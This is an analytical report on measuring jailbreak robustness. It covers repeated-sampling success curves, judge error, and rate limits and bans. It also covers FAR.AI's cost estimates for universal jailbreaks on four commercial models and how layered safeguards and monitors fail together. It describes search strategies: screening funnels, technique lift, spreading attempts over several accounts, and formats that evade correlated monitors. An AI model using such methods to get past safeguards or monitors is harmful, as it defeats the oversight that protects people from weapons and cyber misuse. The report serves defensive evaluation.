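| Model | Average fixed part (A) | Average combined barrier | Spread of combined barrier | Typical chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before assistant training | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
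| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.68 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |

Most of Qwen2.5-7B's barrier comes from training, since the version without assistant training has hardly any. Gemma's barrier is almost all fixed, while most of Llama's depends on the variation. The spread matters most to a persistent attacker. If the bell curve is accurate, about one request in 13 to the trained Qwen2.5-7B has less than a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, compared with practically none for Gemma or the smaller Qwen. Biroli concludes that a wide spread helps the defender against very long attacks but leaves some requests easy to break.

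These values don't rank the models by safety, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each model, aiming for a jailbreak rate of 1% to 5%. The judge also flagged answers far too readily. In a human audit of answers from the smaller Qwen, only 14% of those it had flagged were really harmful. A stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, flagged 0.3% of answers instead of 4.4%. When Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter judge, the barriers rose but the predictions remained accurate, which is reassuring about the shape of the curve but not about the percentages. The main results also come from small models and a single English-language set of at most 400 requests. The theory doesn't cover attacks in which the attacker learns from failed attempts.

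Biroli attributes the exponential phase that Halder and colleagues observed to the size of the test set. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends only on that request, and the curve for a single request is exponential. In Biroli's data, the exponential phase began later when the set contained more requests. This explains the pattern on the models Biroli tested, but Halder and colleagues used different attacks, and a strong attack could still give every request a minimum chance of success.

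There is fairly good evidence that the exponent drifts, even in work that assumes it is fixed. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o seemed to do slightly worse than a power law would predict, and that their forecasts were consistently too low for the models they broke most often. Feng and colleagues' predictions were also too low in nine of the 12 cases. The difference is small when extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a fixed exponent will probably underestimate the attacker's success in much longer attacks.

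Biroli also found that a simple statistical readout of the smaller Qwen's internal activity, taken before the model began its reply, accounted for 69% of the differences in how well variations of the same request worked. An attacker with white-box access might therefore be able to discard poor variations without waiting for a reply, but would still have to generate and check them. Other researchers have found a "refusal direction" in the same kind of activity, which separates requests that a model treats as harmful from the rest.

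### Attempts have to be different

All these formulas assume that each attempt is an independent random sample, and this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they found this problem in their own experiment. One of their attacks sent the same text every time to a model with its temperature set to zero and its random seed fixed. The model did generate all hundred replies, but apart from small computing irregularities they were identical, so they amounted to a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature and reran everything. They recommend counting how many of the N replies are distinct, while allowing for filters that return the same stock refusal every time.

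Attempts can differ because of the input, the model's sampling or the safeguards. Best-of-N varies the input, so it still worked at temperature zero, though its success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points on the text models. But the variations that succeed often do so partly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the normal temperature, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time.

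Safeguards can differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on Gemma-2-9B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. In the first, the model itself judges each request as part of writing its reply. This stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the attacker eventually succeeded on 12 requests. The second, a separate classifier, stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded on just 10 requests. If every attempt had the same 4.4% chance of getting past the classifier, the attacker would have succeeded on about 99. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block a repeated input every time or let it through every time, so its failures are concentrated in a few requests. When the model judges the request itself, each attempt also gives it another chance to judge wrongly.

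Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person or program that learns from each refusal should do better on the fiftieth try than on the first, so the formula for a fixed p underestimates their chance of success.

### The judge gets more chances too

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is the attacker's formula with f in place of p. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% error rate would produce a false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 answers, even if the model never gave harmful help. FAR.AI's judge, which wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attacks, would produce a false success on about 90%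 of requests after 100 answers. In practice a judge's errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of answer, so the real figure would be lower, but a judge that is accurate enough for single answers may still be useless for the best of 100.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without any jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature. An automated judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests. A language model using a detailed scoring guide counted successes for 25, or 50%, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Some of the extra responses counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

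Part of the effect of repetition was real, though. When Nguyen and colleagues took a single answer per request, all three automated judges they used scored the same model at 0%. Asking repeatedly raised that to 40% or 50%, a large increase for a model that had seemed to refuse everything. The test covers one old, small model, and the researchers didn't repeat it to see how much the numbers vary.

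Judging errors can also lower the measured success rate. If a search stops at the first flagged answer, a false alarm can end it before it reaches a real success. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand and threw out the false alarms. They think these early stops explain why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at high N, and they warn against reading the plateau as a limit on the attack.

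### Limits on repeated attempts

Attempts on a commercial service are neither free nor unlimited. He and colleagues list usage quotas, rate limits, and abuse detection that can lead to warnings, restricted access or a suspended account. Because of these obstacles, and because an outsider can count calls exactly, they measure an attack's effort by the number of calls to the target model. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead measures effort by the amount of computation, and fits a curve in which success rises quickly and then levels off. He and colleagues object that outsiders can only estimate how much computation a closed model uses, and that the same amount can involve very different numbers of calls.

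A rate limit caps the number of attempts (N) in a given period but doesn't change each attempt's chance of success (p). It slows the attacker down, which matters most when p is small. At 100 attempts a day, an attacker needs about a day on average to succeed if p is 1%, and over three months if p is 0.01%.

Account bans change the calculation more, because failed attempts now carry a risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of ever succeeding on that account is then

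p / (p + q − pq)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. With unlimited attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Using ten accounts would raise the chance from 17% to about 84%, provided the developer didn't connect them. A ban therefore hinders an attacker roughly as much as the money, effort and risk of exposure involved in opening a new account.

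Account monitoring also undermines the assumption that attempts are independent, because a long series of near-identical harmful requests is easy to notice. Later attempts may face closer scrutiny, which lowers p as the attack goes on. Neither the Beta law nor the barrier model includes this effect, so both probably overestimate the chance that a long, repetitive attack succeeds against a closely watched service. Their predictions are less informative about a patient attacker who spreads a few well-chosen attempts over weeks.

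None of this applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can make as many attempts as the hardware allows and nobody else sees the failures.

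## What a search costs on four commercial models

An attacker on a commercial service pays for every failed attempt, and pays again to test whether an attack that worked on one request works on others. In July 2026, FAR.AI published estimates of the total cost for four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model and counted the universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that passed its 75% threshold in at least one subject area.

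### Choosing 1,500 attacks out of hundreds of millions

Timm and colleagues sort their 67 techniques by function. Twenty-three are "core strategies", which carry the harmful request and can be used as attacks on their own. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a character for the model to play. Seventeen convert text into another form, such as a code or a picture, and six are scripted messages sent after the model's first answer. Most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them instead of copying the wording, because developers tend to block prompts that have circulated widely.

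A variant has one core strategy, any selection of the 21 additions, at most one conversion and at most one follow-up. If every combination made sense, there would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

variants, where 18 and 7 include the option of having no conversion or no follow-up. Ruling out the combinations that don't fit together still leaves hundreds of millions. The team allowed only one conversion per variant because a chain of them tends to produce text that the model can't read.

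The team drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One red-teamer specified the remaining 500, also spread evenly at about 22 per core strategy, and chose the other parts of each variant from experience of what tends to work. These choices weren't tailored to any particular model or subject.

Half of the 360 harmful requests asked for specific technical information with little use except to cause harm, and didn't mention a purpose. The other half made the harmful purpose plain. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical request, and they agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where some requests might have an innocent use. When the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

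Trying every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team instead used a funnel with three stages, and applied it separately to each subject area:

1. The variant faces eight requests and goes on if it works on at least four.
2. It faces 24 new requests and goes on if it works on at least 12.
3. It faces all 72 requests in the area and counts as universal if it reaches the 75% threshold.

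The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, and only the variants that pass it need further attempts. A variant with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 20% has about a 6% chance. Testing in stages therefore saves most of the expense and misses few of the jailbreaks the search is meant to find.

The judge probably rejects more working variants than it wrongly passes. The threshold is 75%, so a worthless variant would need more than 50 false alarms in one area to pass. Missed jailbreaks have a much larger effect. At the judge's average miss rate of 23.6%, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify. At the 33% miss rate for biology, it would score 67% and fail.

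The real effect must be smaller than that, since hundreds of variants passed on Grok 4.5, and ten passed in biology on its predecessor. The best jailbreaks probably produce fuller answers, which the judge detects more easily. Still, the published counts are likely too low, especially in biology.

The judge also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. It compares each answer with a list of harmful details that the team compiled from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to the same request. If both models make the same mistake, it can count as a harmful detail. Timm and colleagues didn't test accuracy, but argue that lost accuracy couldn't account for such large differences between models. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but someone who pays for a universal jailbreak may still get instructions that don't work.

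### What random search and the expert found

The results split the four models into two pairs.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
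| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, about one random variant in 16 was a universal jailbreak, so someone without expertise would soon have found one with this toolkit. The expert's pool was half the size of the random pool, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. The expert's variants were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

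The expert did better largely by leaving out techniques that didn't help. To see which techniques helped, Timm and colleagues compared the success rate of random variants that included a given technique with the rate of those that didn't. The difference is the technique's "lift", so rates of 12% and 8% would give a lift of four percentage points. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lift. Five others that appeared in the random variants, but that the expert never used, had lift near zero or negative. Random variants often included several of these.

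The two searches had similar patterns of success. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five subject areas by success rate, once for each search. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more often and didn't find different kinds.

That conclusion is sound for this experiment, but the expert had little chance to find anything else. Both searches used the same 67 techniques. The expert also had to spread the variants evenly over the core strategies and couldn't revise them after a refusal. A red-teamer who can invent techniques might well find weaknesses that random mixing misses.

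The expert's jailbreaks did work in more subject areas. Most of those from random search were universal in only one, while many more of the expert's were universal in three or more. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told The Cognitive Revolution that the broadest worked in four areas. He was surprised that so many of the effective techniques weren't technical, and compared them to "social engineering a rather credulous individual". He also said that most of the techniques work only in combination.

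The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that universal jailbreaks are rare in the toolkit, but some could still exist. Just as 100 refusals in a row can't rule out a small chance of success per attempt, 1,000 failures among randomly chosen variants can't rule out that up to about 0.3% of all variants are universal. In a space of 100 million variants, that would be 300,000 jailbreaks.

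The judge probably didn't miss many successes on these two models. In an earlier check, people read 100 randomly chosen attempts on each of two related models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks. The test was also slightly harsher on the two strong models, because the team first screened them at a medium reasoning setting while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that turning on reasoning in an older model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points.

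A more serious limit is that every attack was static. Gleave said the team left out attacks that adapt to refusals because it wanted a minimum standard that any model should meet, and because such attacks cost far more to run. Cisco tested 15 commercial models, and on eight of them the success rates of single-message attacks and longer, iterative attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points. The rate was higher for iterative attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (11.2%, up from 2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (24.7%, up from 2.7%), but lower on three Amazon models. FAR.AI's static test is therefore weak evidence of how well the two strong models would resist adaptive attacks, which have broken some very well-defended systems.

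Other testers have found a similar order. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), a monthly ranking by the security company F5, placed Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last.

### Techniques that help on one model and not another

A technique with positive average lift may not help on a particular model. Timm and colleagues calculated the lift of individual techniques separately for Grok and Gemini and for each subject area. They give three examples of techniques that helped fairly consistently on both models and in every area. Another three raised the success rate for some models or subjects but had little or no effect on others. The public version of the study omits the techniques' names.

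A consistent technique presumably exploits something common to both models' safeguards, while a patchy one depends on how a developer trained a particular model or set its filters. Lift is only a rough guide, because it is an average over many combinations. A technique with no average lift might still be essential to a few successful variants, and one with high lift might add nothing when combined with certain others. An attacker who knew every technique's lift would have a much better list of candidates, but would still have to test them.

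Patterns can also differ between models from the same developer. The team had tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5, using the same variants. In biology, the expert's universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5, and random search found more of them on Grok 4.5 overall.

So SpaceXAI seems to have fixed the worst of its biology problem without making the model safer in general. The drop from ten to zero is small enough that the judge's high miss rate in biology may have contributed, if the newer model's answers were harder to score. But more missed jailbreaks couldn't explain why the other areas got no better. Neither search found universal jailbreaks for the corresponding older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so this measure couldn't show any improvement in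 their newer versions.

### The cost formula

To turn these results into a price, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has their toolkit and works through the variants in random order. The attacker tries each variant on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise tests it on many more. The search ends when a variant passes this longer test. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

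cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K − K₁)] × (V / W) × R

The first term, c, is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the texts and on what the developer charges.

The square bracket is the average number of attempts per variant. Every variant gets K₁ = 8 attempts in the short screen. The share s of variants that pass get K − K₁ more, for a total of K = 103 each.

V is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V/W is the number of variants the attacker needs for each success. The last term, R, is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful variants are near-copies of one another.

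The value of K comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. They accept a 5% risk of approving the worse one and want an 80% chance of approving the better one. This requires

K = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

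This example applies the whole formula to invented inputs. Suppose an attempt costs 4 cents, a tenth of the variants pass the screen, and 20 variants in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant on average, which costs 70 cents. They go through 1,000/20 = 50 variants for each success, which costs $35. If R is 2, the final figure is $70.

If this imaginary attacker skipped the screen and gave every variant the full 103 attempts, the price would be $412. Timm and colleagues calculated both versions for the real models:

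| Model and method | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screen | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
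| Claude Fable 5, either method | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either method | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Where the toolkit found a jailbreak, a quick screen made the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper. Shortening the screen from eight requests to three lowers the typical cost for Grok from $164 to $122. Lengthening it to 30 raises the cost to $323, because the attacker spends too much on variants that will fail.

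The redundancy term, R, is harder to justify. To calculate it, the team measured the techniques each pair of variants shared as a fraction of all the techniques in either. If one variant uses A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two techniques out of four, an overlap of 0.5. For ten equally good jailbreaks with no overlap, R is 1. If every pair overlaps by half, R is 5.5, and if all ten are identical, R is 10, so they count as a single jailbreak.

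Timm and colleagues correctly reason that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do, so the term makes the result a better measure of how exposed a model is. It also makes the result a less accurate estimate of what the attacker in the formula would spend, because an attacker drawing variants at random from this pool is just as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

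The formula gives a lower estimated cost when the threshold for a universal jailbreak is higher, even though jailbreaks that work on 90% of requests are scarcer than those that work on 60%. Confirming that a variant beats a 60% threshold by ten points takes 142 attempts, while at 90% it takes 25, and this saving outweighs the scarcity. The dollar amounts therefore depend partly on how sure the attacker wants to be. The ranking was the same across all the settings the team tried. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak, Gemini came next, and the other two stayed at the limit.

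### Why $24 and $206 can both be right

FAR.AI calculated its best-known figures much more simply, by dividing what it had spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies total spending of about $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 18 at an average of $278, which implies about $5,000. Gemini's average is nearly five times as high, mainly because the team found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok, and partly because testing Gemini cost about 1.4 times as much. A developer could change the cost of testing by altering its prices, without changing its safeguards.

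*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, adds a figure of $24 for cyber requests to Grok, which is the same average for a single subject area. It can be lower than the overall $58 because a jailbreak that works in three areas is counted once in each area but only once overall.

The formula, however, puts Grok's price for cyber at $206, the highest of the four areas where the toolkit succeeded. The attacker in the formula needs only one jailbreak, but that alone doesn't explain the gap, because if one variant in 50 works, each success, including the first, takes 50 tries on average.

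The difference comes from what the formula adds. It assumes the attacker runs up to 103 confirming tests, compared with the 72 requests in the study's own final stage. Near-copies raise the price through R. The formula also counts a jailbreak that barely qualifies as only a fraction of one. It treats a measured success rate of 90% as certain success and anything up to 50% as failure, and scales the rates in between. A variant measured at exactly 75% has only about a 37% chance of passing the longer test, so it adds about a third of a jailbreak to W but a whole one to the simple average. Grok's cyber jailbreaks were probably numerous but similar to one another, or close to the threshold.

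The $58 for Grok is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology. Neither figure, then, supports the launch announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested".

An entry of "over $14,200" means that no variant succeeded. W is then zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, the largest expected number of successes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. With a pool of 1,000 variants, this assumes that about one in 333 works. If the true share is lower, the search will cost more on average, so the figure is a lower bound.

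This is a bound on an average, though. If one variant in 333 worked, an attacker would still have about a 26% chance of finding a working one within the first 100. The bound also applies only if the toolkit contains a universal jailbreak for that model and subject. If it doesn't, this kind of search won't find one, however much the attacker spends. The bound doesn't apply to the cost of other methods, such as one that learns from refusals.

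The bound is the same for every model and subject where the team found nothing, even though the models' prices differ, and it doesn't change when the attacker skips the screen. So it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to jailbreak than Grok is in biology. The "more than a hundredfold" difference in FAR.AI's announcement compares this bound with the $58 average, which comes from a different calculation. When both numbers come from the same calculation, the difference is still more than a hundredfold in chemistry, where $14,200 is about 139 times Grok's $102, but only about 69-fold in cyber.

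*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that its figures show how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the cost of building it, the expert's hours and the replacement of banned accounts. They also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, and in December 2026 it put the chance of getting past the chemical safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These percentages aren't search costs, because they don't show whether an attack that worked once would work on the next request.

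### Measuring effort in computation

Dollar figures depend on a developer's price list. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead, which makes attacks of very different kinds comparable. They use a standard approximation for the work a model does to process a text:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × length of the text in fragments

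By this formula, a reply of 250 fragments from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion operations. At each step, a gradient-based optimiser computes a gradient, which takes about as many operations as three readings of the text, and then tries 128 candidate strings, which take one reading each. If the request and the string together come to 100 fragments, one step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 trillion operations. That is about as many as 52 replies, but a test that counts steps would treat one step and one reply as equal.

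Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten small open-weight models in three ways: with this kind of optimiser, with a second model that rewrites the request after each failure, and with eight well-known templates chosen at random. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. They mainly measured the average computation used per request by the time half the requests had been broken. For the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, this was 400 trillion operations with the optimiser, 39 trillion with the rewriting model and 23 trillion with the templates. The templates used the least computation and still broke 94% of requests within ten steps, compared with 97% for the rewriting model and 73% for the optimiser.

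Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the effort of jailbreaking a model one request at a time, with a new search for each. FAR.AI instead estimates the cost of finding a single attack that will work on most requests in a subject. The attacker can then reuse that attack for the price of an ordinary message.

Computation can also be a misleading measure of a model's resistance, because it depends on the model's size. The optimiser used 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, which has half a billion parameters. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times as much computation, and most of the increase would have happened even if the two were equally easy to break. With the templates, computation rose only 2.8-fold. An outsider attacking a commercial model also doesn't pay directly for its computation.

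*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids both prices and computation by counting how many attack strategies a tester tries before the first success. It borrows its mathematics from medical studies of survival time, with each harmful request in the role of a patient:

survival(s) = the share of requests that no strategy has broken after s tries

The opposite curve shows the share broken by each point, and the area under it gives a single score that is higher when jailbreaks turn up early. This score is easy to measure on any model, but it depends on the order in which the tester tries the strategies and ignores how much each one costs.

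Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the ranking of models by resistance can change with the attack, which matters for interpreting FAR.AI's prices. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training slightly increased the computation needed for the template attack, from 21 to 25 trillion operations, and increased that for the rewriting attack from 31 to 45 trillion. But it made the model easier for the optimiser to break. The optimiser broke half the requests to the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations, and never reached half on the original within ten steps. They think this is because the extra training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like an optimiser's strings.

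Testing with only templates would have made the safety-trained model seem a little harder to break, while testing with only the optimiser would have made it seem much easier. FAR.AI's prices come from one kind of attack, static combinations of known techniques. Another kind could easily change the order within each of its two pairs of models, but probably wouldn't reverse the wide gap between the pairs.

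## How resistance differs by developer, version and subject

FAR.AI's prices show a wide gap between two pairs of models, but not what causes it. The UK institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has also found wide gaps, and its comparisons help narrow down the causes.

### Hours of expert work

The widest gap is between two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, the AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes of an expert's time to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the second it needed over seven hours. Davies gave two more comparisons in the talk on the institute's work:

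| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One model, different subjects | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 30 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the one that took seven hours. The times therefore measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, and a long time doesn't mean a system is safe from one.

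Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and a single fix can change it a lot. The 10-minute attack on the older system used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack was new. Once a developer blocks the known attacks, an expert has to invent one, which can take hours instead of minutes even if the system is no harder to attack in any other way.

According to Davies, each time developers made progress, the institute's team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The fortyfold difference may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved. Still, seven hours is about one working day for one specialist. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, and it cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

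Open-weight models are much quicker to attack than well-defended closed ones, about 15 times easier according to the written summary of Davies's talk. But the institute found that some closed models were about as quick to break as open ones, and so were some otherwise strong models on certain subjects. Keeping the weights private lets a developer add outer safeguards, but this helps only if the developer adds them. For open-weight models, one possible remedy is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute sees early evidence that this can work, but it isn't clear how precisely developers can target the knowledge they want to leave out.

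More recent timings are for cyber requests. The institute took six hours to develop its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports, and often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. These times aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the subject differs and the testers' access may too, but they show no sign of another fortyfold rise.

### Do smarter models resist better?

Davies recalls that some people expected models to become smart enough to recognise a harmful request in disguise and decline it. The institute tested this with data from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared the average success rate of attacks on each model with that model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

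Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but many didn't fit the trend.

This is decent evidence against a strong effect, though the comparison doesn't separate capability from other factors. The companies with the most capable models can also afford the most safety work, so investment may account for part of even this weak trend. A capable model released with few safeguards would weaken the trend and hide a real benefit of capability. Comparing models that one developer trained in much the same way would be more informative.

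*HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences from an earlier generation. Within a family of models, such as the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Robustness varied much more between families, which suggested that training methods and data mattered more than size.

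Mazeika and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model specifically to withstand machine-optimised strings. It resisted the best-known attack of that type much better than Llama 2, even the 13-billion-parameter version. But it did worse than Llama 2 against attacks in which a second model rewrites the request in ordinary language.

Results for the three GPT-5.6 models look similar. OpenAI reports that on the most severe biology prompts, without the outer safeguards, the flagship Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, the cheaper Terra 95.0% and the cheapest, Luna, 94.6%. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 also resisted about equally well when OpenAI attacked them with jailbreaks that adapted over a conversation, again without the outer safeguards. Sol was clearly the more capable of the two, scoring 95% on the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5.

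The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new robustness training techniques. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of training and capability. But capability had also risen between GPT-5.5 and Sol with no such gain in resistance, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

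The institute's timings probably provide the best evidence on this question. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. The model is equally intelligent in both cases, so the thirtyfold difference must come from something specific to biology.

### Where the investment goes

The institute attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much effort they put into building, testing and deploying safeguards, and to their decisions about which systems get the strongest ones. A monitor may cover only one kind of harm, leaving the model much easier to jailbreak on the others. This would fit FAR.AI's results for Grok, whose resistance improved from one version to the next on biology but not on the other subjects.

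OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which would take a single processor about 80 years. Four private organisations also attacked the system for more than a month.

Resistance depends on the subject as well as on how much a developer invests. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, so a developer can block such requests broadly without disturbing many customers. Blocking cybersecurity requests as broadly would disrupt more legitimate work. Anthropic's list of high-risk activities that it expects to block on Claude Fable 5, for example, includes penetration testing and exploit development, which are both part of ordinary security work. Whether such a request is harmful depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, and a classifier can't reliably tell that from the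 text. A developer could therefore spend the same amount on both subjects and still have weaker protection for cybersecurity.

Protection also varies within a subject. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in a category their safeguards were supposed to cover.

Greater capability can also help the attacker. If a model understands a language or code that its monitor doesn't, the attacker and the model can exchange messages the monitor can't understand. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable Claude models lost less of their accuracy when jailbroken. A developer that improves a model without improving its safeguards may therefore make it easier to attack and more useful to the attacker.

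### How layers combine

Much of the investment goes into layers. A successful attack has to get past the model's refusal training, any classifier on the input and any monitor on the output, all in the same exchange, and still leave the model able to give a useful answer. If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply:

chance of passing every layer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance that an attack gets past one layer. With three layers that miss 10%, 5% and 5% of attacks, the result is 0.025%, or one attack in 4,000.

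Layers rarely fail independently, because an attack that confuses one tends to confuse the others. The general formula for two layers is

chance of passing both = p₁ × (chance of passing the second, given that the attack passed the first)

Suppose one attack in 20 uses an unusual format. Each of two layers misses 80% of attacks in that format and 1% of all the others. Each layer's overall miss rate is then about 5%, so independent layers would let through one attack in 400. The real figure is

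0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 3.2%

or about one in 31. It gets worse once the attacker notices the pattern. An attacker who uses only the unusual format gets through 64% of the time, although neither layer has changed.

OpenAI's test of its best automated jailbreak suggests that real failures cluster in this way. The test used hacking tasks that each involve hundreds of actions. With the outer safeguards' blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved only 10%, even before OpenAI's later fixes, which means the outer safeguards provided nearly all of the protection on these tasks.

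The 10% success rate is still surprisingly high for a long task. If the safeguards judged each of 200 actions independently, an attack would have to pass each check about 99% of the time to finish one task in ten. Yet the system's two-step monitor missed only about 19% of the cyber material in OpenAI's set of hard test cases. Many actions in a hacking task look harmless and would pass anyway, but much of the remaining difference is probably because the misses were clustered, so that when the jailbreak hid one step from the monitor, it tended to hide the next.

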